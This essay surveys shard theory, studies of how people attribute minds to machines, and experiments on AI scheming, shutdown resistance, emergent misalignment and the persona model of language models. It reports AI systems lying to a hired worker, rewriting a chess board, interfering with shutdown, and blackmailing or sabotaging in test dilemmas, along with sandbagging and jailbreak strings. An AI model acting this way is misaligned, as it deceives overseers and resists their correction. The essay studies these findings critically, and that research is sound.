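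Some evidence supports the picture of competing influences. In the lamprey, an eel-like fish, different brain regions handle different actions, such as fleeing or attaching to a rock, and the region with the strongest signal controls the muscles. Some critics respond that this was already known, and that the correct parts of shard theory restate earlier neuroscience. Nobody has explained how to recognise a shard among the cells of a brain, or produced a mathematical version of the theory that makes precise predictions.

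Other critics doubt that human kindness would survive in a machine much more powerful than the people around it. They note that children learn to cooperate among others who can resist them, and that few people treat animals as well as they treat each other. Defenders of the approach reply that parents are far more powerful than babies and usually love them, and that some people care enough about animals to give up meat. These cases prove that an intelligent mind can care about the powerless, but they don't show how to produce that concern reliably, which is why Turner and Pope want to know the mechanism.

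Feedback can also reinforce the wrong behavior. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The robot learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Children deceive their parents too, but parents can usually understand what their children are doing.

### Do genes shape values after all?

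Twin studies provide the most direct objection to shard theory. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half of the genes that vary between people. If a trait is more similar in identical twins, researchers attribute the difference to genes. Suppose identical twins' scores on a test of political attitudes correlate at 0.65 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.45. The usual estimate of heritability, the share of the variation between people that goes with genetic differences, is twice the gap:

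2 × (0.65 − 0.45) = 0.40, or 40 per cent.

Studies do find that political attitudes are partly heritable, and critics ask how this can be so if people learn their values.

Turner replies that genes can affect what people learn without encoding it. Mathematical ability also seems to be heritable, but our ancestors never needed calculus, so natural selection can't have hardwired it. Genes might instead affect how quickly some part of the brain learns or how its cells first connect. In the same way, a child who startles easily might grow up to favour stricter policing without having inherited any opinion about the police.

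Heritability is also a poor measure of how much genes contribute to having a trait at all. Almost everyone is born with ten fingers because of their genes, but most people with fewer have lost some in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low. High heritability for political attitudes therefore doesn't prove that political values are innate, and zero heritability wouldn't prove that genes play no part in why people have values.

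The objection is still a problem for anyone who hopes to use the human recipe. Pope and Turner accept that evolution supplied some nudges, such as towards friendship and away from disgusting things. If human values depend heavily on those nudges, engineers who copied only the brain's general method of learning would get different values. They would also need to find the right nudges or replace them with carefully chosen training.

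### Natural selection as a comparison for training

Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, yet it produced people who use contraception, adopt unrelated children and consume calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a warning about AI training. When our ancestors had few options, wanting sex and sweet food was a good enough substitute for wanting descendants. Better technology then let people satisfy those wants without having more children. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise come to want something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training, and its developers might not notice until it was capable enough to get that thing without being helpful.

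Pope rejects the comparison in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (artificial general intelligence), another essay in the series. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host introduced shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Evolution, human learning within a lifetime, and AI training compare as follows.

| | Natural selection | A human lifetime | Training an AI |
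|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Connections in one brain | Connections in one network |
| What guides the changes | How many descendants survive | Rewards such as a sweet taste, and errors in prediction | A score that the developers choose |
| How often changes occur | Once a generation | Continuously | After every batch of examples |

Natural selection adjusted genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself. It never adjusted anyone's brain in response to what that person was thinking. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, or some 12,000 generations, which allowed far fewer adjustments than a brain makes while growing up. AI developers, by contrast, adjust the network that will make the decisions.

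Yudkowsky and Soares treat people's liking for ice cream as a case of evolution selecting for one thing and producing another. Pope argues instead that a child likes ice cream because the child ate some and found it rewarding, which is what one would expect from learning. By the same reasoning, developers who don't want an AI to acquire a taste for something can avoid rewarding the AI for it.

Pope has the stronger argument about which process most resembles training. But the comparison with a human lifetime is less reassuring than it may sound, because people don't end up wanting exactly what their reward system responds to. Most people, for example, would refuse the reward machine discussed earlier. So both sides expect a trained system to care about something other than its training score. Pope and Turner think researchers can learn to predict what the system will care about and use rewards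 to shape it, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the result depends on too many details for anyone to control with present methods.

The comparison with a human lifetime also has gaps. Current assistants spend most of their training predicting text, which no child does, and they have no body or inherited liking for smiling faces. *An Anthropomorphic AI Dilemma* points out that an AI can resemble a human mind in many ways and differ from it in many others. A system might learn from rewards much as people do and still acquire very different values, because it started with different wiring and received different rewards.

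### Observations that would help to settle it

People in this debate agree on more than their tone suggests. Almost all accept that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values and that a good enough planner could seek power as a means to other goals. Their remaining disagreements are mostly about five premises that researchers can investigate.

| Premise | Observation in favour | Observation against |
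|---|---|---|
| Training produces systems with lasting goals of their own | A system works towards the same unrequested outcome across unrelated tasks, and finds another route when blocked | Its apparent goals change with the wording of the request and end with the task |
| Safeguards hold in new situations | A system that learned to accept shutdown in office work also accepts it in a very different setting | It accepts shutdown only in situations like those in its training |
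| Rewarding good behaviour produces concern for people, not just for approval | The system behaves equally well when it has good reason to believe nobody will check | Its behaviour gets worse when mistakes are hard to detect |
| People acquire most of their values by general-purpose learning | Changing what a child finds rewarding changes the child's later values in predictable ways | Specific values appear on schedule in children who lacked the relevant experiences |
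| People will keep control of which AIs get copied | Companies can find and delete any version they no longer want | Versions that are hard to delete spread without anyone choosing them |

Some of these observations would be hard to interpret, because a language model that resists being switched off may be imitating the many stories it was trained on about robots that refuse to die. The coffee derivation suggests a way to tell the difference. A model that resists for instrumental reasons should resist more when a shutdown would do more damage to its task, and should stop resisting when another system will finish the work just as well. There is no particular reason to expect a model that is imitating fictional robots to respond to either change.

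## Studies of how people attribute minds to machines

People attribute human motives to things much simpler than AI, even a moving triangle. Psychologists have studied this habit since the 1940s.

### A film of two triangles and a disc

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a silent film of about two and a half minutes by shifting cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened.

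Thirty-three participants described the shapes as living things, usually people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man arrives to meet a girl, finds that she has brought another man, and fights him. Only one woman wrote almost entirely about shapes entering and leaving a rectangle, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person each one was. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered, a bully or something similar, and half said that two men were fighting over a woman. Viewers who agree this closely must be responding to something in the film, which Heider and Simmel identify as the shapes' movements. The small triangle and the disc seem to belong together because they enter and leave together, and the large triangle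 seems to win the fight because it hits more often and drives the small one backwards.

The psychologists had arranged those movements, so viewers may have been recognising human intentions that really did lie behind the film. Heider and Simmel also showed the film backwards to a third group of 44 viewers, which produced a sequence that presumably nobody had planned as a story. All but two of these viewers still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner and the disc had come to kill him. In another, a couple were arguing over their child.

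The main finding has held up. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* reports that 66 people who watched 32 new videos also attributed social motives to the shapes without prompting, though some did this much more than others.

Viewers could describe a cardboard triangle as angry without believing that it was. Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chases" in their own summary of the film, because a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated. A story about a bully is an efficient way to remember two and a half minutes of movement.

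### What ELIZA's users supplied

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, often called the first chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA*, the program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it, and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it kept the words between "you" and "me" and replied, "What makes you think I hate you".

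If ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a neutral remark or reused something from earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman who has been talking about her father types only "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program was only reusing a sentence it had stored, though the reply looks like a shrewd connection.

Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because therapists can ask naive questions without seeming ignorant. If you mention a long boat ride and a therapist says "Tell me about boats", you assume he has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum noticed that speakers make this assumption themselves and then defend it by crediting the listener with knowledge and insight.

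Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet when she tried it she soon asked him to leave the room. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* discusses the same wish for privacy. Weizenbaum concluded in a 1976 book, quoted in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024), that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

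"Delusional" seems too strong a word for ELIZA users who wanted privacy, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that the illusion of understanding comes from the interpretation people do in every conversation, including the many in which they only half follow each other. He thinks Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study that process. Weizenbaum outlined suitable experiments but never ran them, so the evidence about what his users believed is mostly anecdotal.

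### When people see more of a mind

In *On Seeing Human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed a theory of what makes people more or less likely to treat objects as people. They predicted that people anthropomorphize more when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand and control what is in front of them, and when they lack company.

The first factor is based on people knowing more about being human than about being anything else. Anything that resembles a person brings that knowledge to mind, and Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me* gives eyes and a voice as typical triggers. In 2014 Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley tested the idea in a driving simulator. Participants whose self-driving car had a name (Iris), a gender and a woman's voice trusted it more than participants who used the same car without them. *Humanlikeness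 as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026), a review of research on robots, lists experiments in which a human-like shape, voice or gestures had similar effects, as did presenting the robot as a member of the user's own group. These experiments support the general idea, but none of them repeats the driving study.

The wish to predict and control may explain why so many people swear at a computer that has crashed. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) asked 32 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much each of 30 gadgets had intentions, emotions and a mind of its own. Some participants read that they could program Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal, either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read only that it would do one or the other. Gadgets described as unpredictable averaged 2.02, and those described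 as predictable averaged 1.69.

The difference is reliable but small, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale. An association between humans and unpredictability probably doesn't explain it, since 62 per cent of a separate group said predictable movement was more typical of a human. Waytz and colleagues also scanned people's brains during a similar task and found activity like that seen when people think about other people's minds. This makes it less likely that people were only speaking figuratively, but it doesn't show that they believed the machines had minds, because readers presumably think about the minds of fictional characters too.

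A much larger study gives this factor some support. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, surveyed 885 Americans and found that people attributed more human traits to gadgets that seemed harder to control. But they only measured how controllable the gadgets seemed and did not vary it, so the result can't show which caused which.

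Xiao and colleagues mainly studied loneliness, where the theory's predictions have held up worst. *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008) had reported that lonely people saw gadgets as more human and believed more in religious agents such as God, and that making people feel lonely had similar effects. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (2016) found the link again in 178 people, and found that thinking about a close, supportive relationship weakened the tendency to anthropomorphize. Xiao and colleagues found little or no sign of the link in a sample of 885, which is large enough to measure a correlation to within about 0.07 either way.

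The failure isn't conclusive. *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #750* notes that many answers were at the bottom of the scale, which makes any correlation hard to detect, and that measures meant to capture the same thing agreed poorly. In comments published with the editor's assessment, *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Chambers, 2024), a reviewer pointed out that critics could blame the dated gadgets but could equally have complained if the team had replaced them. Hedrih (2023), in *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*, describes three studies in China that found the opposite, with people who felt more connected to others seeing more human traits in robots. It would be unwise to assume that people who see a mind in a chatbot do so because they are lonely.

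### How many people think chatbots have minds

*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes that many users ascribe psychological properties to chatbots, while most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious. It also warns that people can type the same words in different states of mind. Someone who types "you really understand me" may believe it, be playing along, or mean only that the answers are useful.

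Survey results depend heavily on the question. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues reported in 2025 that one in five American adults thought some AI systems were already sentient. In a survey also published in 2025, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked for probabilities instead. The median member of the American public gave a 5 per cent chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2024, and the median AI researcher gave 1 per cent.

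In an earlier survey of 300 Americans by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024), about two-thirds attributed at least some possibility of conscious experience to ChatGPT. This much higher figure includes everyone who chose anything above the lowest point on the scale, even people who thought consciousness very unlikely. All three teams collected their answers before today's assistants existed, so current figures may be quite different.

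Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more subjective experience to it. Frequent conversation may make a chatbot seem more like a person, or people who already see it that way may enjoy talking to it more. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the most extreme cases, conversations in which users had developed delusions. Every participant treated the chatbot as sentient and expressed friendship or romantic interest. One told it, "I believe your still as self aware as I am as a human". Because the researchers studied people who had already developed delusions, their results don't show how common such beliefs are among ordinary users.

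ELIZA's users had to supply almost all of its apparent understanding themselves, but the chatbot in these logs contributed to the impression that it had a mind. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. We can't tell from the logs whether the user's message caused the change, since a conversation may have been heading that way already. But a user who concludes that the chatbot is sentient may be relying partly on what it wrote about itself, which is weak evidence.

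### Which cues matter, and for what

In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues measured 14 human-like behaviours in chatbots, including expressing empathy and using the word "I", and checked with 1,101 people that these behaviours predicted how human-like users found a system. Most of the behaviours first appeared only after several exchanges, so a test based on single replies would miss them. *Positive emotional responses to anthropomorphic virtual learning assistants among university students* (2026) found that human-like expressions and movements made an on-screen teaching assistant feel more socially present. Warm, humorous wording did the same in a separate study, so we can't tell from these results which kind of cue works better.

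Human-like cues can also increase trust in what a system tells people. In an experiment with 2,165 Americans, Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) had some people only read a system's answers, while others also heard them spoken. Those who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like and its information as more accurate.

Yet people who believe a system has feelings don't necessarily trust it more. Colombatto, Fleming and the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) let 410 people revise their decisions after seeing a language model's advice. People who considered the model more intelligent followed its advice more, while those who attributed more emotion and experience to it followed it slightly less, if anything. A company that gives its assistant a warm voice may therefore change several of its users' beliefs about the assistant at once, and some of these may make users more likely to follow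 its advice while others make them less likely to.

### Researchers do it too

Technical training doesn't remove the habit of anthropomorphizing machines. In a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Ibrahim and Myra Cheng analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were common in work on language models and becoming more so.

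Describing a machine in mental terms is weak evidence that the writer thinks it has a mind. An engineer can write that a network "knows" a fact as shorthand for a claim about what it will output, much as Heider and Simmel wrote that one triangle chased another. Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about the assumptions such language leads researchers to make, and they question five that affect how people build and test models. One is that a model has to reason in natural language, as a person thinking aloud does, though researchers have also trained models to pass intermediate results forward as lists of numbers. Another is that tests designed for people are the right way to evaluate models, which may lack the everyday competence that test designers can assume in people.

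Ibrahim and Cheng accept that human comparisons are often useful, but they object that researchers try too few alternatives. Critics of experiments on AI scheming have a related worry about words such as "wants" and "lies".

### Why over-attribution doesn't prove an attribution wrong

These studies help to explain why human goals come to mind so quickly when people think about AI, and why an illustrator might draw a bug-eyed monster that is attracted to human women. They don't show that any particular attribution is false, since the same habit leads people to say, correctly, that a dog wants its dinner.

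The habit of attributing minds to mindless things weakens the evidence that an impression of a mind provides. In Heider and Simmel's first group, 33 of 34 viewers (97 per cent) described shapes in a film as living things. Even if everyone would describe a creature with a real mind that way, the description would be only about 1.03 times (1/0.97) as likely when a mind was present, so it would hardly change the odds that one was. The film is an extreme case because it was made to look like a fight, and viewers may not have believed what they described. But the same reasoning applies to an impression formed while chatting with an assistant.

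Weizenbaum also described the opposite mistake. Once a program's workings are explained, he wrote, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. That was right for ELIZA, which only matched keywords, but it would fail as a general rule because a complete explanation of a human brain would presumably also consist of steps that each involved no intelligence.

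Changing the situation gives better evidence than either reaction. A system that was pursuing a target would change course when the target moved. The large triangle in Heider and Simmel's film seems to chase the disc, but it would have followed the same path if they had removed the disc from every frame.

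## Experiments on what AI models pursue

Researchers can test whether a human word for a language model's behaviour predicts what the model will do next, because they can change its situation and see how it responds. If a model "wants" some outcome, it should work towards it in more than one setting. If it "deceives" a user, it should have the true answer available when it gives a false one. If it "protects itself", it should resist being switched off even when it has nothing left to do. Many experiments don't include such tests. Researchers find that a model did something alarming and describe it in words that would fit a person who had done the same.

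### The apes that seemed to talk

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They focus mainly on studies of *scheming*, which means pursuing unintended goals covertly and strategically.

The ape research began well. Allen and Beatrix Gardner took an infant chimpanzee named Washoe from the American space programme, raised her like a human child, and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", apparently inventing a phrase for something new. Francine Patterson, who called herself the mother of a gorilla named Koko, reported that Koko had learned more than 1,000 signs. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to take his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to Africa to interpret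 for wild chimpanzees.

Terrace then went through recordings of Nim, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right ones without realising it. One "sentence" of sixteen signs consisted of "give", "orange", "me" and "eat" in shifting order, with a single "you" at the end. A chimpanzee that had learned only that more signing brings food sooner would produce the same signs. Funders withdrew after Terrace published his results in 1979.

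"Water bird" impressed people because nobody had worked out how often such a combination would occur by chance. Washoe may have named the swan, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" separately.

Summerfield and colleagues find that work on scheming also relies on striking stories. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and told the worker that it was blind. People who retell the story usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. The full conversation isn't public, so outsiders can't check how much the researcher hinted.

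Other studies lack a comparison that could rule out a dull explanation. In a well-known study of "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test, models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects after the researchers had told them to. The result shows that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as hacking, since the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also have played badly. (Summerfield and colleagues accept the charge against OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games.)

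A frightening scenario can also make an ordinary result look sinister. Nobody would worry if a model was told to recommend one dessert, read that another was better, and wavered between them. But when a model wavers in the same way between finishing a job and shutting down, people report that AI is trying to avoid shutdown.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to some of the vocabulary. One team found that models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated. But classifying transcripts doesn't show that a model knows its own situation, just as sorting photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't show that a program knows whether its own computer is indoors.

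None of this shows that scheming is unlikely. Summerfield and colleagues give reasons to expect it: training can reward the wrong thing, the training text contains many human schemes, and models already set themselves intermediate goals that nobody requested. They also admit that the comparison with chimpanzees is imperfect because AI abilities are growing fast. They accept that a model able to scheme is a risk even if it never does so unprompted, but they consider this risk smaller because people can tell a fully obedient model what to do.

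### Resistance to being stopped

The dispute over self-preservation shows how much a better comparison can change the interpretation of a result. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that several leading models sometimes interfered with attempts to stop them before they finished a task. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research that describes AI failures in human terms, treats this as a claim about self-preservation, as did many readers.

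Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) traced much of the behaviour to pressure to finish the task and to unclear instructions, which gave the models two conflicting orders without making clear enough which came first. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in all three models tested. It also disappeared when the order to stop came after the work was done, although a model trying to preserve itself should still have resisted then.

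The researchers who ran the original experiments found that clearer instructions did not always end the resistance. But they say they never attributed it to a general wish to survive, and their paper's title gives incomplete tasks as the cause. They also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing orders, than when it came from the user. Few people would have predicted this from how employees behave.

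Some researchers replied that the theory of instrumental goals predicts that models will resist in order to finish a task, so the simpler explanation shouldn't reassure anyone. Nanda answered that the source of the goal matters. If a model takes its goal from its instructions, better instructions can change its behaviour. A goal that persisted from one conversation to the next would be much harder to remove. The experiments give little evidence of goals that persist in this way, but they don't rule them out.

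### Bad code and a worse character

Instructions can't explain every case of misconduct. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Summerfield and colleagues praise the study for carefully testing how far the effect spread.

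Marks and colleagues think careless code and hostility to humanity, which seem unrelated, are connected because both suggest the same sort of person. According to their persona selection model, a network learns in pre-training to simulate a huge cast of characters, including real people, fictional people and the AIs of science fiction, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example is therefore evidence about the Assistant's character, and its effect depends on what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

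Some invented numbers show how quickly such clues could add up. Suppose the network starts out treating the Assistant as 99 per cent likely to be a decent programmer and 1 per cent likely to be a malicious one. Decent programmers slip an unrequested flaw into one program in a hundred, and malicious ones into every second program. After one flawed program, the odds of decent against malicious fall from 99 to 1 to

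(99 × 0.01) : (1 × 0.5), or about 2 to 1.

After a second, the malicious programmer is about 96 per cent likely.

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, both programmers would have supplied it and the odds would have stayed at 99 to 1. Real models behave similarly. When researchers trained a model on the same flawed code but had the users request it, the model did not become broadly hostile. Marks and colleagues compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act and does not encourage bullying the way praise for real bullying would. The result also counts against the idea that bad code simply damages a model, since the code was the same whether or not users asked for it.

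Other experiments fit the pattern. Training a model to use archaic bird names led it to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

### What researchers found inside

If post-training selects a character that the network could already simulate, the network should contain traces of that character before post-training. Several teams have looked for them. In 2025 Wang and colleagues examined versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned and found a pattern of internal activity they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations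 from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

Lu and colleagues found a similar link for good behaviour. They identified a direction in several models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. Helpful, professional characters are near the Assistant's end. The same direction exists before post-training. Some conversations, including emotional ones, moved models away from the Assistant's end, and the models then behaved less like an assistant.

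These findings are stronger evidence than anything a model writes about itself, because the researchers changed the internal pattern and watched the behaviour change. But Marks and colleagues point out that patterns from human writing may be easier for people to interpret than patterns a network develops from scratch, so researchers may find mostly the first kind. Post-training does add some new patterns, but in one comparison they made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

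The character's origins also show in odd remarks. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about hiding its secret goal, and it completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in its post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips, but paperclips are the stock example in stories about AI takeover. The remark is better evidence of which stories the network has learned than of a goal the model would pursue elsewhere.

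### Mistakes that no person would make

Some behaviour is harder to explain as that of a humanlike character. Models capable of advanced mathematics have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, answered no, then apologised and answered yes. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with requests they normally refuse, though any character would have no obvious reason to find gibberish persuasive.

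Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the limits of the simulating network. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted him to be wrong or may not know any better. Either way, the author is trying to write the character. Their account would be hard to defend if the text served a quite different purpose, such as passing coded messages to readers through the numbers.

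This is a plausible account of each mistake. But if humanlike behaviour supports the persona selection model and all other behaviour counts as a fault in the simulation, very little could count against the theory. Smith and Miller made the same complaint about Nisbett and Wilson's theory of introspection. The persona selection model is more convincing when it predicts an experiment's result, as it does with the requests for insecure code.

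### The character and the network

Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant for the same reason it makes sense to attribute them to Hamlet. An author can't write Hamlet's next line without some idea of what Hamlet wants, and a reader who understands him can guess what he will do. Likewise, someone who knows that Claude prefers not to answer harmful questions can predict that it would rather not be retrained to answer them, whether or not anything feels like a preference to Claude.

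Attributing the Assistant's wishes to the network would be like attributing Hamlet's to Shakespeare. The network also writes the words of villains in stories, and it continues computer code when the text looks like code. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual markings of a conversation, it did not write the poem but continued the text as if the request were a line in a data file.

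Summerfield and colleagues also compare models to actors, but draw a more sceptical lesson. We learn nothing about how an actor treats people at home from watching him break kneecaps on stage as a gangster, and we may learn nothing about a model's conduct elsewhere from watching it commit blackmail in a contrived story. The two views are compatible. If the same Assistant appears in every situation, its character is a good guide to what users will encounter, but if a new scenario can produce a different character, we can learn little about it from a test in another scenario.

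An AI model may also have goals that belong to none of the characters it plays. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent with its own goals, which plays the Assistant but could stop. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character to present in a way that serves a goal none of the characters has.

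They give an example in which it is unclear whether the word "deceives" applies. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies. Or it might simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, who sincerely doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The user is equally misled either way, but in the second case a detector that looked for signs of a character lying would find none.

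One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the network writes as the user. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant solving a probability problem, which the model prefers, and tails meant helping to poison a city's population. They stopped the message just before the result and let the network complete it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many such tosses, the network before post-training gave heads and tails about equal probability.

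The network may therefore have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have affected how it writes other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles which. They see a reason to expect most purposeful behaviour to come from characters, since adapting a skill the network already has is easier than building a new one. But programs that learned chess and Go from random play pursue victory without simulating anyone, so training can produce purpose in other ways. Much longer post-training might do so in language models, although Marks and colleagues did not notice their character-based account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.

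### Whether good character carries over

If the Assistant is a single character, improving its conduct in one kind of situation should also improve it in very different ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar prediction. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed or sabotaged people in fictional dilemmas, for instance to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

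| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Declining temptations much like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on the users' own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% or less |

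The last row is surprising because in the advice conversations a user faces the dilemma and the model only talks, while in the tests the model faces the dilemma and can act. Training on these conversations worked as well as 28 times as much training on situations that resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like situations, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

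When preparing the examples, the team had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, giving advice was not enough, and the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from good reasons for an action than from the action alone.

Fiction also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories about AIs that behave well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The persona selection model predicts this, because the stories give the network better characters to draw on.

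Another result supports the persona model but is less comforting. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in one of the fictional dilemmas when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Training had apparently improved a character called Claude more than the network's representation of how AIs behave. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think.

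Marks and Olah also worked on this study, so it isn't an independent check of their theory. It used mostly small and medium-sized models, and its tests cover only some of the ways a model could do harm.

Later experience at the same company has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He is summarising work on recent models and gives no figure to compare with those of Kutasov and colleagues, and his "often" leaves room for their successes. Still, his summary counts against expecting a model to have a character in the way that a person does. A person who becomes more honest at work usually becomes somewhat more honest at home, but developers have to check whether a change in a model's behaviour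 carries over from one context to another.

Another expectation based on people failed in a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. Models that often reason about how developers are evaluating them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, whereas people tend to behave better when they know that someone is watching. Part of the difference seems to come from what a model thinks the test is about. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had noticed something similar in one model, whose reasoning often raised the possibility that getting round the shutdown was the real puzzle. A person who thinks a locked door is part of a game will also try to open it, so the comparison with people may have failed here because it left out how the model understood the situation.

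### How far to trust a misalignment rate

Percentages like these depend on how the answers are scored. In most studies of emergent misalignment, another language model, called the "judge", scores each answer, and the researchers count an answer as misaligned if its score passes some threshold. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers repeatedly, changing the judge and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

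They also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on odd but harmless material. The judge marked 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers as misaligned after training on examples of unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.52 per cent after training on crude material about bodily functions. So if a model gives misaligned answers 6 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, we can't attribute all of them to the malice that such code implies. The persona selection model might explain these results too, since a person with crude tastes may also be rude in other ways. But almost any unusual training might weaken a model's earlier safety training, and a low overall rate isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

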